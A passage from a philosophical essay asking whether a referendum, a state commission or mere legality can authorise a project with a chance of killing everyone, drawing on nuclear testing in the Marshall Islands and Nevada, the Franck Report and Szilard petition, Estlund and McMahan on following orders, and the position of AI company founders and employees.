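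However, both theories mainly explain why the losing side should obey, not whether the government may expose people to a risk of death. Estlund says that someone can have authority over you even if you wrongly withhold your consent to it, but he does not extend this to coercion "or other invasive actions". A patient's refusal of an operation still counts even if the patient is wrong to refuse. Perhaps the 98 million have a duty to pay their share of the project's cost, but it does not follow that anyone may switch the technology on.

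The same problem is clearer if the vote stays at 51 to 49 but the risk rises from 10% to 50%, and then to 99%. Almost nobody would think that a narrow vote makes a 99% chance of human extinction permissible. A supporter of the strong thesis could reply that an informed electorate would never vote for that. This is probably true, but the thesis is about what voters may authorise, not what they are likely to want. If there is any level of risk that a vote cannot authorise, the strong thesis is false as stated. Its supporters could still say that 10% is below the limit, so the particular objections matter.

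### People in other countries

About 96% of the people at risk live outside the country and could not vote. The 102 million who voted in favour are about 1.3% of humanity.

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have some influence over it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's legal code. They illustrate it with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a Texas billionaire fires sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get a milder climate, others get worse storms, and one country sends soldiers to stop him. Fung and Gray then suppose that the United States is well governed and its people fully support the scheme. The countries with worse storms would still have had no say.

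In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin argues that national borders were only ever a rough guide to who should vote together. Neighbours used to be the people whose actions affected you most often and most deeply, so it made sense to decide things with them. Now a state can seriously affect people on the other side of the world. He would leave local matters to local voters but add a higher tier of government, with limited powers, in which everyone affected across borders could vote for representatives.

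The usual objection is that this principle would give too many people a vote. An American interest rate decision affects borrowers in Brazil, but few people think Brazilians should vote on it. Robert Dahl, the critic of nuclear guardianship, thought the principle was probably the best available but worried about this consequence. He mentioned a Latin American friend who said, half seriously, that his people should be able to vote in American elections. In an earlier article, Goodin accepted something close to this and proposed giving everyone in the world a vote on any decision that might affect them.

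For the referendum, the narrower versions of the principle give the same result as the broad one. *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered* (Hultin Rosenberg, 2020) would include only people affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to take. The government has told its voters about the 10% risk, so the consequence is foreseeable. *The All Affected Principle* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) would weight each vote by how much the decision affects the voter. This might give a Brazilian borrower a tiny fraction of a vote on American interest rates, but a foreigner who could be killed has as much at stake as a citizen.

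Some philosophers would instead give a vote to the people who are subject to a state's laws. This would still give many foreigners a vote on at least some laws because, as Goodin points out, states now apply certain laws, such as those against terrorism, to anyone anywhere in the world. *Enfranchising all subjected* (Goodin and Arrhenius 2024) reconstructs this principle as sympathetically as possible, but still finds serious difficulties with it and concludes that it needs the all-affected principle to supplement it. In any case, the foreigners' complaint about the referendum is that the project may kill them, and they would have that complaint whether or not they had to obey the country's laws.

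Christiano proposes a more practical compromise, in which outsiders generally respect a democratic country's decisions because its members' interests matter as much as outsiders' interests do. Outsiders should also have some say in decisions that affect them, for now through fair negotiation between representative governments. Respecting another country's decision makes sense if that country has more at stake than outsiders do. It usually does in decisions about its own schools and pensions, but not in decisions about a project that could kill everyone.

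Goodin's higher tier would answer this objection if it existed. But if all the world's adults voted and the result was again 51 to 49, well over two billion people would have voted against a risk that might kill them. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) argues that the whole debate about who should vote wrongly treats democracy as an ultimate value. The criticism is fair here, since people want a vote on such a project largely to protect themselves from it, and they get no protection from a vote they lose.

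### Testing in the Marshall Islands

The United States took the Marshall Islands from Japan in 1944 and governed them from 1947 as a United Nations trust territory. It had promised to protect the inhabitants' health and land. Between 1946 and 1958 it tested 67 nuclear weapons there, with a combined yield of about 108 megatons, compared with roughly one megaton for about 100 atmospheric tests in Nevada. The islands' remoteness was an obvious reason for testing the largest bombs there, but testing there also meant that the people nearest to those bombs could not vote out the government responsible.

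In February 1946 an American commodore asked the 167 people of Bikini to leave their atoll for the good of mankind. They agreed, but the Navy had already chosen the atoll for nuclear tests, so they probably had no real choice.

Nobody consulted the people of Rongelap about Castle Bravo, the 1954 nuclear test that yielded three times what its designers expected. Fallout reached their atoll within hours, but the Navy did not evacuate them until two days later. Early estimates put their whole-body dose at 175 rads, enough to cause vomiting, and many also suffered burns and lost hair. That April, Marshallese leaders petitioned the United Nations to end the tests. The UN Trusteeship Council allowed them to continue with more precautions, and the United States exploded another 50 or so weapons in the islands.

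In 2010, researchers at the National Cancer Institute estimated that fallout from US nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands would eventually cause about 170 cancers among the roughly 25,000 people who lived there during the testing period, in addition to 10,600 that would occur anyway. Among the people exposed on Rongelap and a neighbouring atoll in 1954, the fallout accounted for more than half of the expected cancers.

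When the Marshall Islands became self-governing in free association with the United States in 1986, a $150 million fund settled all claims from the nuclear tests. A tribunal later awarded more than $2 billion for illness and damaged land, but the fund could pay only a small part. The Marshallese government asked Congress for more in 2000, and the State Department advised that the request had no legal basis. Marshallese voters had approved the agreement containing the settlement in 1983, with 58% in favour. The settlement also ended the claims of those who voted no, including any who had been on Rongelap in 1954.

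Even a perfectly fair referendum in the United States would not have answered the islanders' complaint. American voters could decide which dangers to accept for themselves to deter the Soviet Union, but they had no right to accept them on behalf of the people of Rongelap. The trusteeship gave the American government authority over the islanders for their benefit, which makes that authority harder to use as an excuse for endangering them.

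### Future generations and children

If the project goes wrong, it also prevents every later generation from existing. Those people cannot vote, and no reform could let them.

Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation*, denies that this breaches the all-affected principle, because we cannot affect people who will live several generations from now. A well-known argument supports something like this claim, which sounds absurd at first. A large enough change in how people live also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations a different set of people will be alive. None of them can say that the earlier decision made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. And if the project kills everyone, no later people will exist to object to it.

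This reply does not cover the roughly 2.4 billion people now under 18, who exist, could die, and are mostly too young to vote anywhere. Their parents can vote with them in mind, but some of those parents will be among the 51% and others among the 49%.

In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons argue that we owe something to future generations even if we cannot harm any particular future person. They use a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing which generation they belong to. Nobody in that position would want earlier generations to have followed principles that made extinction more likely. Porter and Gibbons see the resulting duty as part of fair cooperation over time.

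Even if they are right, the duty only limits what present voters may decide, however many of them agree. It does not give future people a vote. Some democratic theorists have proposed an official to speak for future generations, or a legislative chamber of randomly chosen citizens who would not face re-election. Either could improve the debate before the referendum. But future people could not have appointed the official, so the official's approval would not amount to their consent.

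### The people who voted against

The 98 million who voted no may be killed by a risk they refused. But democratic governments often risk the lives of people who voted against them. A legislature can declare war by a small majority and draft the sons of people who opposed it. It can also raise a speed limit, which endangers people who opposed the change. If the losing side had a veto, the minority would be deciding for the majority instead.

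This reply shows that a majority may sometimes impose a risk of death on a minority, but not that the majority's size alone makes it permissible. People who accept a draft usually think that the war is necessary, the burden is fairly shared and the danger is limited. Christiano also denies a majority full authority over a persistent minority, meaning a sizeable group that almost never gets its way. The 98 million are not necessarily such a group, since many of them may have been on the winning side in the previous election.

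A government could require a two-thirds majority instead of a simple one. A simple majority makes sense if wrongly approving a project is about as bad as wrongly rejecting it. But building a machine that kills everyone is much worse than delaying a useful one, so it seems reasonable to make approval harder to get. Many legal systems similarly require a jury to be unanimous, or nearly so, to convict. However, a higher threshold favours doing nothing, which may be the deadlier option if an asteroid is approaching.

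### Downwind of Nevada

The people who lived near the Nevada test site were a minority within the country that carried out the tests. Most of them could vote, but Utah did not let Native Americans on reservations vote until 1957, six years after testing began.

The Atomic Energy Commission avoided testing when the wind was blowing towards Las Vegas or Los Angeles. This probably reduced the number of people exposed, but it meant much of the fallout landed on small towns in Nevada and Utah. In 1957 the commission gave residents a booklet advising them not to worry about the fallout. Later estimates based on the National Cancer Institute's dose figures range from 11,000 to 212,000 extra thyroid cancers across the country.

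Nearly 1,200 people sued the government over the nuclear tests. In 1984 a federal judge ruled in favour of 10 of the first 24 victims whose cases he considered. An appeals court reversed the decision three years later, holding that the law does not allow people to sue the federal government over policy judgments and that the way officials had run the tests was such a judgment. So the public authority that was supposed to make the risk acceptable also gave the government a defence against paying compensation, which a private company that spread radioactive dust over a town would not have had.

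Congress apologised in the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990 and offered $50,000 to people who had lived in certain counties and developed certain cancers. By the time the programme lapsed in June 2024, it had paid about $2.6 billion to more than 40,000 people, including uranium miners and test-site workers. It never covered people in New Mexico who had lived downwind of the July 1945 test.

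A budget law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025 revived the programme. It raised the payment for people downwind to $100,000 and extended eligibility to all of New Mexico, Utah and Idaho. It also covered some communities exposed to waste from the Manhattan Project, including parts of Missouri and Kentucky. Claimants have until the end of 2027 to apply. Adjusted for inflation, the new payment is worth less than $50,000 was in 1990. The law left out Guam, Montana and Colorado, which an earlier Senate bill had included, and it did not cover the Marshall Islands.

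Having a vote eventually helped these people. Senators from New Mexico and Missouri pressed for the changes for years, while the Marshallese have no senators. But the help came 80 years after the first test, when most of the people it had exposed were dead.

### Losing the power to reverse the decision

American voters could also turn against testing. In the 1956 election, Adlai Stevenson proposed stopping hydrogen bomb tests and lost heavily to President Eisenhower. Public concern about fallout kept growing, and Eisenhower suspended testing in 1958. In 1963, after both superpowers had resumed testing, the Senate approved a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere. The public had made a mistake, or at least had changed its mind, and could act on that because it had survived its earlier choice.

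The voters in the referendum can reverse their decision while the project is under way, but they might not get the chance afterwards, because the project could kill everyone.

A defender of the vote can point out that many democratic decisions are permanent. A government cannot bring back dead soldiers or restore a valley after flooding it, and a decision to delay a cure is just as final for the patients who die waiting. The public would also have a 90% chance of surviving with all its powers intact, and it could cancel the project at any time before the end.

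The last point is a good reason to hold a second vote just before the dangerous stage. But extinction, unlike other permanent decisions, removes the people whose continuing agreement gave the government its authority. After a disastrous war, the survivors can remove the leaders responsible and change the rules for the next one. Some constitutions already forbid majorities to abolish the source of the government's authority by ordinary political means. Germany's, for example, does not allow any majority in parliament, however large, to amend away the principle that all state authority comes from the people.

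Christiano objects to a majority taking away one citizen's vote for two elections because this publicly treats that person as an inferior. That objection does not apply to the project's 10% chance of ending everyone's votes for ever, because extinction treats everyone alike. He even says that major injustices do not cancel a democracy's authority unless they amount to public inequality. But he allows that principles unrelated to democracy can limit what a majority may do, and a duty not to risk killing billions of people is an obvious candidate. So if the vote is not enough, it is mainly because of what the project might do, and less because of any flaw in the vote.

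### Whether voters can judge such risks

Porter and Gibbons argue that democracy may be bad at preventing existential catastrophes, by which they mean extinction or a permanent dystopia.

An individual vote almost never changes an election, so voters have little reason to spend months studying a difficult subject. Porter and Gibbons cite decades of research showing that many voters do not know basic facts about their own political system. Voters also have little reason to correct their biases, since a false belief about policy does them almost no personal harm and giving it up may lose them friends. Politicians gain more from benefits that people will notice before the next election than from preventing a disaster that may never happen.

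These failings matter more for existential risks because most such risks are complex and individually unlikely, and many are far off. Porter and Gibbons give the example of misaligned AI, which people cannot properly understand without some computer science and decision theory. A country also cannot learn from its mistakes here, because nobody recovers from an existential catastrophe.

They argue only that there is some reason to stop treating equal voting rights as a requirement of justice, so that societies can experiment with other liberal systems, such as giving more power to better-informed voters or choosing legislators by lot. Other considerations, such as the self-respect that people get from political equality, could outweigh this reason. They do not conclude that democracy should be abandoned, and they say that they do not know which system would be safest and that it might be democracy.

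The proposed experiments would be hard to interpret. As Porter and Gibbons acknowledge, we cannot wait for an existential catastrophe to see which system handles it best. A society could compare how well different systems handle pandemics or climate change, but a system that does well on those might still misjudge a new technology.

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They criticise the small field of existential risk studies for relying on values few people share. Many of its best-known works treat a permanent halt to technological progress as a catastrophe in itself, which makes dangerous technology look more necessary than it would to most people. Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to debate the field's policy proposals and a wider public to approve them before governments act.

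They give three reasons. The future of humanity is a shared project, so leaving people out of it needs a very good justification. Large and varied groups often solve problems better than small groups of experts, because their members make different mistakes. And voters are a safeguard because they are unlikely to accept a serious risk of being killed.

Porter and Gibbons answer the second reason by arguing that a varied group beats the experts only if its members are competent enough, and they doubt that most voters are. Both sides may be partly right, because they describe different procedures. The evidence of voter ignorance mostly concerns ordinary elections, while Cremer and Kemp rely heavily on assemblies whose members spend weeks with expert evidence. Porter and Gibbons themselves think that randomly chosen bodies would reduce ignorance more than most reforms would, though they suspect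 that a body that screened out the worst-informed citizens might do better still.

The third reason depends on who bears the risk. Cremer and Kemp note that democracies seldom let famines happen, and that surveys find little public support for using nuclear weapons. But most Americans approved of the bombing of Japan in 1945. In a 2017 study by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, nearly 60% of Americans said they would approve of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city to avoid losing 20,000 American soldiers. Most American voters did not live downwind of the nuclear tests in Nevada, and none lived on Rongelap. Voters' self-interest should be a better safeguard against extinction, which would kill them too. It may even make them too cautious, as some people think it has with nuclear power.

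Letting experts decide without the public has its own dangers. Cremer and Kemp describe how the threat of nuclear war led the American government to adopt unprecedented secrecy, which weakened democratic control of the military and did little to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. They also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments had wider emergency powers, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster.

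### What is left of the weak mandate thesis

The weak thesis is only that a mandate is necessary, so the referendum does not refute it. Someone who accepts the thesis can still say that the government must not go ahead with a 10% risk.

A builder needs voters' approval even if voters are bad at judging the risk, just as a surgeon needs a patient's consent despite knowing more medicine. Porter and Gibbons could object that it makes no sense to require approval from people who judge the risk badly. But if voters are badly informed, the builder still needs a valid mandate and will find it harder to get, because voters have to know what they are approving. The alternatives that Porter and Gibbons want to permit would also have to benefit the citizens who lose political power and give everyone a fair chance at public office, so a company whose founder appointed himself would not qualify.

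The foreigners' objection is more serious for the weak thesis. If a mandate has to come from everyone at risk, no national government can provide it, and the thesis rules out both the Manhattan Project and every AI company. Some people will accept that result. Others will say that a builder needs at least a national vote, and that people abroad are owed something more, perhaps through joint control by several governments. This second version of the thesis is easier to apply, but anyone who holds it must accept that the required mandate leaves out most of the people in danger.

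The weak thesis also needs an exception for emergencies. If an asteroid were due to hit in three days and a laboratory could deflect it at a 1% risk to everyone, few people would want the laboratory to wait for a referendum. The case is convincing because the danger is certain and there is no time to ask. AI companies claim a similar exception when they say they cannot wait because of their rivals, but they have been making that argument for years, so there has been time to hold a vote.

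## What a commission changes for the person who builds

Even if a government has a valid mandate for a dangerous project, each person asked to work on it must decide whether to take part. A physicist at Los Alamos could say that Roosevelt had decided to build the bomb, but the founder of an AI company cannot say anything similar. How much this difference matters depends on whether public orders lessen a builder's responsibility.

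A state commission might mean that the builder does nothing wrong, because the decision to build belongs to someone else. In Shakespeare's *Henry V*, a soldier says on the eve of battle that if the king's cause is wrong, "our obedience to the King wipes the crime of it out of us". McMahan, in *On the Moral Equality of Combatants*, points out that the soldier is claiming more than an excuse. A conscript whose officers would shoot him for refusing has an excuse, which reduces his guilt for doing something wrong. Shakespeare's soldier thinks he does nothing wrong. But if obedience alone made that true, it would also clear the generals who fought for Hitler.

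A builder is no less to blame because many others worked on the same project, even one as large as the Manhattan Project. If five people push a car off a cliff with a man inside, each is guilty of murder, not a fifth of one. The number of people does affect what one person can achieve by refusing, since the other four may be able to push the car without help. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers had a better excuse, because they didn't know what they were making, but the leading physicists did.

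A commissioned builder's most promising defence is that they are respecting a fair procedure, even when it produces a bad result. Estlund, who modelled democratic authority on the jury, has developed this defence for soldiers.

### The jailer, the executioner and the soldier

Estlund, in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War*, argues in six steps:

1. A jailer may carry out a sentence he knows to be unjust if a fair trial produced it. Suppose a court gives a man 20 years for embezzling $1,000, and the jailer rightly thinks that anything over five is indefensible. He could let the man slip away after five years, but he ought to hold him for all 20.
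2. For the last 15 years, the jailer knowingly imprisons someone who should be free. So an act can wrong its victim even though the person who carries it out does nothing wrong.
3. The jailer is in the clear because the trial was an honest and competent attempt to find the truth. If citizens simply voted on whom they would like to see in prison, everyone might have an equal say, but the result would give the jailer no reason to lock anyone up.
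4. The same reasoning covers death sentences. If capital punishment is ever just, an executioner may have a duty to kill a prisoner she knows is innocent.
5. A democratic decision to go to war can do for a soldier what the trial does for the jailer, provided that open and critical debate gives the country a real tendency to fight only just wars.
6. A soldier whose government meets this standard therefore acts rightly in obeying an order to fight, even if the war is unjust.

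Estlund adds limits. The soldier may first have to contest the order, and the order loses its authority if it would not be close to just even if the government were right about the facts, or if the government's view of the facts is not close to reasonable. On this account, a soldier who correctly believed in 2003 that Iraq was no threat would still have had to fight, if American politics met the standard and the government's mistake was not too unreasonable. Estlund thinks many real declarations of war have lacked this authority.

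McMahan criticised arguments of this kind in 2006, a year before Estlund's paper. He accepts that a jailer must not free a prisoner known to be innocent, though the jailer should seek the prisoner's release by legal means. But he finds it hard to accept that an executioner may kill an innocent person she could instead help to escape. Estlund replies that anyone who treats the two cases differently has to explain why death matters so much more than 15 years in prison. One possible explanation is that a court can release a prisoner and partly compensate him. Estlund sets this aside by assuming that nobody will ever discover the mistake, but real courts sometimes discover such mistakes.

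McMahan also denies that governments decide on war in anything like the way courts decide guilt. Courts presume innocence and follow an impartial procedure, while an American president needs only the approval of Congress, which the president's own party may control. In his 2009 book, quoted in the Mises Institute's *McMahan On Killing in War*, McMahan replies directly to Estlund that the United States has robust democratic institutions yet goes to war more often than any other democracy, and that its procedures do nothing to guarantee that those wars are just. Estlund could answer that he asks only for a tendency towards just wars, but a country's record is evidence of its tendencies.

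McMahan (2011), in *Duty, Obedience, Desert, and Proportionality in War*, sees a different value in democratic procedure. Leaders who can lose office have to consider the citizens who will fight and pay for a war. This protects voters but does little for the people their country attacks.

This leads to what is probably his best objection for dangerous technology, which is that a convicted man usually belongs to the society the court serves and has benefited from its protection, while the victims of an unjust war have no such tie to the state that attacks them. Renzo (2025), in *Fighting Unjust Wars*, makes a similar point, although he defends a limited duty to obey. A convict may have a duty to accept his own country's verdict, but people in another country have no duty to accept the harm from a mistake by a government that has no authority over them. Renzo also applies this to a state that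 orders its citizens to dispose of toxic waste in a way that harms its neighbours. If the harm is a chance of human extinction, almost all the potential victims live outside the country that gave the order.

Renzo argues that a legitimate government's order creates a duty that other duties can override. People may weigh the government's reasons for themselves once they are justified in thinking, with enough confidence, that it has made a mistake. The more serious the possible injustice and the more likely an error, the harder they have to look. A physicist who suspected that a test might ignite the atmosphere would have had to look very hard. *Between Traditionalism and Revisionism* (2023) argues that neither Renzo nor Estlund has shown that soldiers have a duty to obey at all.

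Estlund's later paper, *The Weight of Authority in War* (2025), claims only that his view is neither obvious nor absurd. He concedes there that authority must lapse when the wrong is severe enough, as with an order that would contribute to the imminent collapse of civilisation. So someone who was sure that a machine would kill everyone could not defend building it by pointing to an order. The concession doesn't settle what to do about a 1% risk that a careful government has decided to accept, and Estlund could still say that this decision is the government's to make.

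### Acting without orders

The two philosophers disagree less about people who act with no orders at all. French, a military ethicist who criticises McMahan, notes that nobody tries an executioner for murder when a court has condemned an innocent person. But an executioner who used the state's equipment on someone no court had sentenced would be a murderer. Estlund similarly suggests that a private citizen may not be entitled to kill invaders whom a soldier under orders could kill, at least when the invaders threaten the country's independence but nobody's life. The decision whether to fight may belong to the society.

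McMahan agrees that soldiers should not normally start even a just war on their own initiative. His reasons are mostly practical, and he allows rare exceptions. If American peacekeepers had been able to stop the massacres in Rwanda in 1994, he thinks they could justifiably have done so against orders.

McMahan doubts that an order is enough to make killing permissible, but like Estlund he usually wants there to be one. That is awkward for a founder who has no such order but claims to be building a dangerous technology to protect the world. The founder can reply that these arguments are about killing people on purpose, which no AI company sets out to do.

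### The scientists who objected

Estlund's defence applies to a builder only if the government has properly examined whether the work is right. The scientists who objected to using the atomic bomb in 1945 had reason to doubt that the government had done so.

On 2 June 1945 Arthur Compton told his staff in Chicago what Stimson's advisory committee had concluded about the bomb. *The Franck Report and Its Critics* describes the flurry of activity that followed. Within days, seven scientists under the physicist James Franck had written *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They did not claim to speak with authority on national policy, but they said that scientists could no longer disclaim responsibility for how others used their discoveries, because this one was so much more dangerous than earlier ones. They also felt obliged to speak because they were among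 the few people who knew of a grave danger.

In their report, Franck and colleagues proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. The United States might then use it against Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved. They were asking for a much broader mandate than the project had ever had. The project's authorities were angry enough to ink out parts of every copy. A censor changed the statement that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone" so that it referred to tactics rather than the people in charge of them.

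The government did consider a demonstration. A scientific panel of Oppenheimer, Compton, Fermi and Lawrence reported on 16 June that it could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. The panel added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems the bomb had created. Oppenheimer was right that training in physics does not qualify anyone to decide when to bomb a city, but the panel had just given its opinion on that question. Its disclaimer therefore mainly weakened the case of scientists who disagreed.

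Szilard, whose 1939 letter with Einstein had helped start the project, then wrote a petition to Truman. Teller declined to circulate it at Los Alamos, and later said that Oppenheimer had persuaded him not to. He wrote to Szilard that the accident of having worked on the bomb should not give the scientists a say in how it was used.

Szilard (1945), in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, took the opposite view. Many of his colleagues blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, although those who protested could have lost their lives and the scientists risked only their superiors' displeasure. Szilard added that the American public's ignorance of the choice it faced "increases our responsibility". Estlund's jailer can leave the question of guilt to the court because the court is dealing with it. Szilard argued that the public could not deal with a question it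 had never heard of, so those who knew about the bomb had to raise it.

In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), Szilard and 69 others asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms. If Japan did refuse, they wanted Truman to weigh the moral issues and make the decision himself. They signed the final version on 17 July, the day after the first nuclear test. They were contesting an order in the way Estlund recommends, without claiming a veto. But neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, which reprints the text as *Szilard Petition*.

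Estlund's argument is hard to use in defence of the scientists who kept working on the bomb. He says that severe restrictions on public debate count against a government's authority, and in 1945 there was no public debate about the bomb. In his later paper, the case for obedience is strongest when, among other conditions, the government has weighed any significant arguments held by the person it commands, but Truman had not seen the scientists' petition.

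Truman's apparent belief that the target was purely military doesn't make the order to bomb Hiroshima binding either. Estlund allows that an order to attack a civilian might still bind a soldier if the commander reasonably mistook the civilian for a combatant. But Truman's advisers knew that Hiroshima was a city, and the government as a whole could not reasonably make a mistake that its own officials could have corrected.

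McMahan argues that the scientists had to judge the work for themselves and needed good evidence before helping to kill people. After Germany's defeat, the usual reason for continuing was that the bomb would end the war with Japan and save lives. McMahan would not accept this reason, because he considers the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities to be the intentional killing of innocent people.

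Rotblat reconsidered when he learned that Germany had given up on building a bomb, and he is the only scientist known to have quit the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience. In an essay 40 years later, he recalled that many of those who stayed were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some thought it would save American lives, and a few worried about their careers. Most, he wrote, were content to let other people decide how to use their work. His departure did not noticeably slow the project, but it ended his own part in building a weapon whose original purpose had gone.

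### The contractor and the chief executive

Companies also worked under the commission. In late 1942 the Army asked the chemical company DuPont to build and run the plants that would make plutonium. Critics had called DuPont a "merchant of death" for its profits from explosives in the First World War, and it did not want that reputation again. It agreed to work for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and gave up any patents. In his memoir, Groves says that the directors approved the contract without turning over the papers in front of them that explained its purpose. After the war, government auditors asked for 33 cents of the fee back because the work had finished early.

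Forgoing the profit gave people less reason to suspect that DuPont was building the plants for money. It did not make the project right, and directors who chose not to read about it were relying completely on the government's judgment. DuPont did not risk much financially, since the government covered its losses as well as its costs. But its position was very different from that of an AI company's chief executive:

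| | Oppenheimer | DuPont | An AI company's chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who started the project? | Scientists proposed it and Roosevelt ordered it | The Army asked the company to join | The founders, often including the chief executive |
| Who set the pace? | Groves, under wartime pressure | The Army | The chief executive, under pressure from rivals and investors |
| Who could stop it? | The president | The president, though DuPont could have declined | The chief executive and the board, for their own company |
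| Who owned the result? | The government | The government | The shareholders |
| Who profited? | Oppenheimer drew a salary | DuPont received a dollar | The founders, staff and investors |

In every row, the chief executive has more control or more to gain than Oppenheimer or DuPont had. His position is closer to Roosevelt's, but nobody elected him. He therefore can't use Estlund's defence, which is for people who carry out a decision that a public body has made with proper care. Estlund observes that having a boss doesn't give a mugger the right to use violence. A company's board may review the chief executive's plans, but it has no public authority to give him.

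One advantage of a private builder's control is the power to stop. If Oppenheimer had decided on the eve of the test that it was too dangerous, he could have resigned or argued with Groves, but he could not have cancelled it. A chief executive who decides that an AI model is too dangerous can withhold it. For someone who cares mainly about preventing a disaster, it may be better for the person who understands the danger to have that power. But the same person can decide to continue, and has a financial reason to do so.

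### An employee who thinks the company should not have this power

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models, after almost seven years at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, where he mostly studied the risks of advanced AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the chance that advanced AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic itself could play a serious part in that. He writes that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk". In a footnote he adds that ideally no single government or multinational project would be either, though he is less sure that this is achievable.

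Carlsmith also believes nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that its medical and economic benefits do not currently justify the danger. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build it is that someone else would do so anyway. He would prefer governments and companies to ensure nobody builds it until they understand far better how to do so safely.

He joined anyway because he thinks the world is probably better off with Anthropic. An AI company can do things that outsiders can't easily do, such as study the most advanced models for signs of danger and publish the results. He also thinks a person can do good work inside an organisation that does harm overall, so his decision does not depend entirely on whether Anthropic is good for the world.

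Carlsmith defends taking his job by applying the estimate thesis to it, arguing that the risk will probably be lower if he takes the job than if he doesn't. This defence doesn't rely on orders, and it is compatible with his view that the company lacks the right to impose the risk. Similarly, a doctor can treat the wounded in an unjust war without endorsing the war. However, the doctor doesn't make the army better at fighting, whereas a better-behaved Claude may also be a more successful product.

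One critic replied that the post read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and accused Carlsmith of rationalising. The critic mainly objected that Carlsmith had overlooked opposing the company from outside, for instance by campaigning for an international treaty. Carlsmith does consider work outside the companies, but answers that people who want to restrain AI can sometimes do more from inside. Another reader defended him, saying he weighed the arguments differently. But the critic has a point about what Carlsmith personally gave up, since a philosopher who writes well about AI risk might have been an unusually effective campaigner.

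Another reader asked what would make it right for Anthropic to drop out of the race. Carlsmith had written that such a time might come, and that he wished he were more confident the company would act on it. But he named no conditions in the post, and without them a company or an employee can easily keep deciding that the time has not yet come.

Others objected to Carlsmith taking shares in the company, because someone who helps judge whether a model is safe should not stand to lose a fortune by judging it unsafe. He acknowledged the conflict of interest but said he would accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his and his family's security, and that he might give them up later.

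AI employees are also freer than the scientists of 1945, which gives them fewer excuses. In *The Moral Responsibility of Volunteer Soldiers*, McMahan (2013) argues that soldiers are culpable for fighting in unjust wars and should therefore be allowed to refuse to fight in particular ones. AI researchers can already refuse work they object to, and can usually find another well-paid job. Szilard's petition was secret, while Carlsmith published his criticisms of Anthropic before he started work there. Anthropic agreed that he could keep writing freely about AI, but he needs its approval for anything specifically about his work there.

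A reader asked Carlsmith why he had not signed the public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. He answered that he supported the right kind of global ban but had hesitated over the demand for strong public buy-in. He wanted to work out what kind of public support an otherwise safe technology should need, especially if ordinary democratic decisions are not enough.

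## Whether a private company needs anyone's authority to build

In November 2025 the interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied. He also told Cooper that he disliked that a few companies and a few people were making decisions about AI, and that this was one reason he wanted regulation (Rogelberg 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*).

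Bolt (2026), in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, accepts that no one chose Amodei and thinks that is fine. Nobody elects the head of a car company either. The fact that no one chose Amodei counts against him only if a private builder needs public authority, and defenders of private initiative have several arguments that it does not.

### What the law does not forbid

In a free country people may do anything that no law forbids, and whoever wants to stop them has to get a law passed. The Wright brothers did not ask Congress for permission to fly. If inventors needed approval for anything that might prove dangerous, officials would decide which ideas people could pursue, and they would tend to refuse, because the public blames them for disasters they allowed but rarely for cures that were never invented. It also seems unfair to judge people by rules that did not exist when they acted. Amodei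 and his colleagues broke no law by founding an AI company in 2021, and no office could have given them permission.

This is a good argument against punishing them, but it does not show that they wrong nobody. A surgeon who overrules a patient's refusal wrongs the patient even where the law allows it. A defender could answer that a general freedom to act benefits even the people it sometimes endangers. That benefit can justify the risks of driving, but not a risk of extinction.

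American law also limits the ordinary freedom to act without permission when the act endangers others. Many states have a crime of reckless endangerment, which usually means consciously taking a substantial and unjustifiable risk of killing or seriously injuring someone. A founder who puts the chance of disaster at 25% is conscious of a substantial risk. The founder and the critics disagree about whether that risk is justifiable, and a prosecution is very unlikely.

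The argument that building is justified if it is legal at home is even weaker when the people affected are foreigners. A farmer in Kenya had no part in making American law, so that law cannot waive the farmer's claims against an American company, even if it spares the company from penalties in the United States. If legality at home were enough, a company could gain moral permission to build by moving to whichever country had the fewest laws.

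### A legislature that could have stopped it

Congress knows a good deal about AI. Company heads have testified to its committees, and the press has reported Anthropic's warning to investors about existential risk. Congress could forbid the training of more powerful models at any time. Yet CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported that, when Cooper's interview was broadcast, Congress had not even required commercial developers to test their models for safety. A defender of the companies can say that an informed legislature which leaves an activity alone has decided to allow it. By that reasoning, the AI companies have better public backing than Groves had, because only seven members of Congress knew he was building the atomic bomb.

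The comparison with Groves is fair, and awkward for anyone who treats the Manhattan Project as a model of public authority. But silence amounts to consent only under certain conditions. Simmons, the philosopher who separated legitimacy from justification, illustrated them in earlier work with a chairman who tells a board that its next meeting will be on Tuesday and asks for objections. If nobody objects, the members have agreed, because they knew the chairman was asking for their consent, had a definite moment to object, and could have done so easily and with little harm to themselves.

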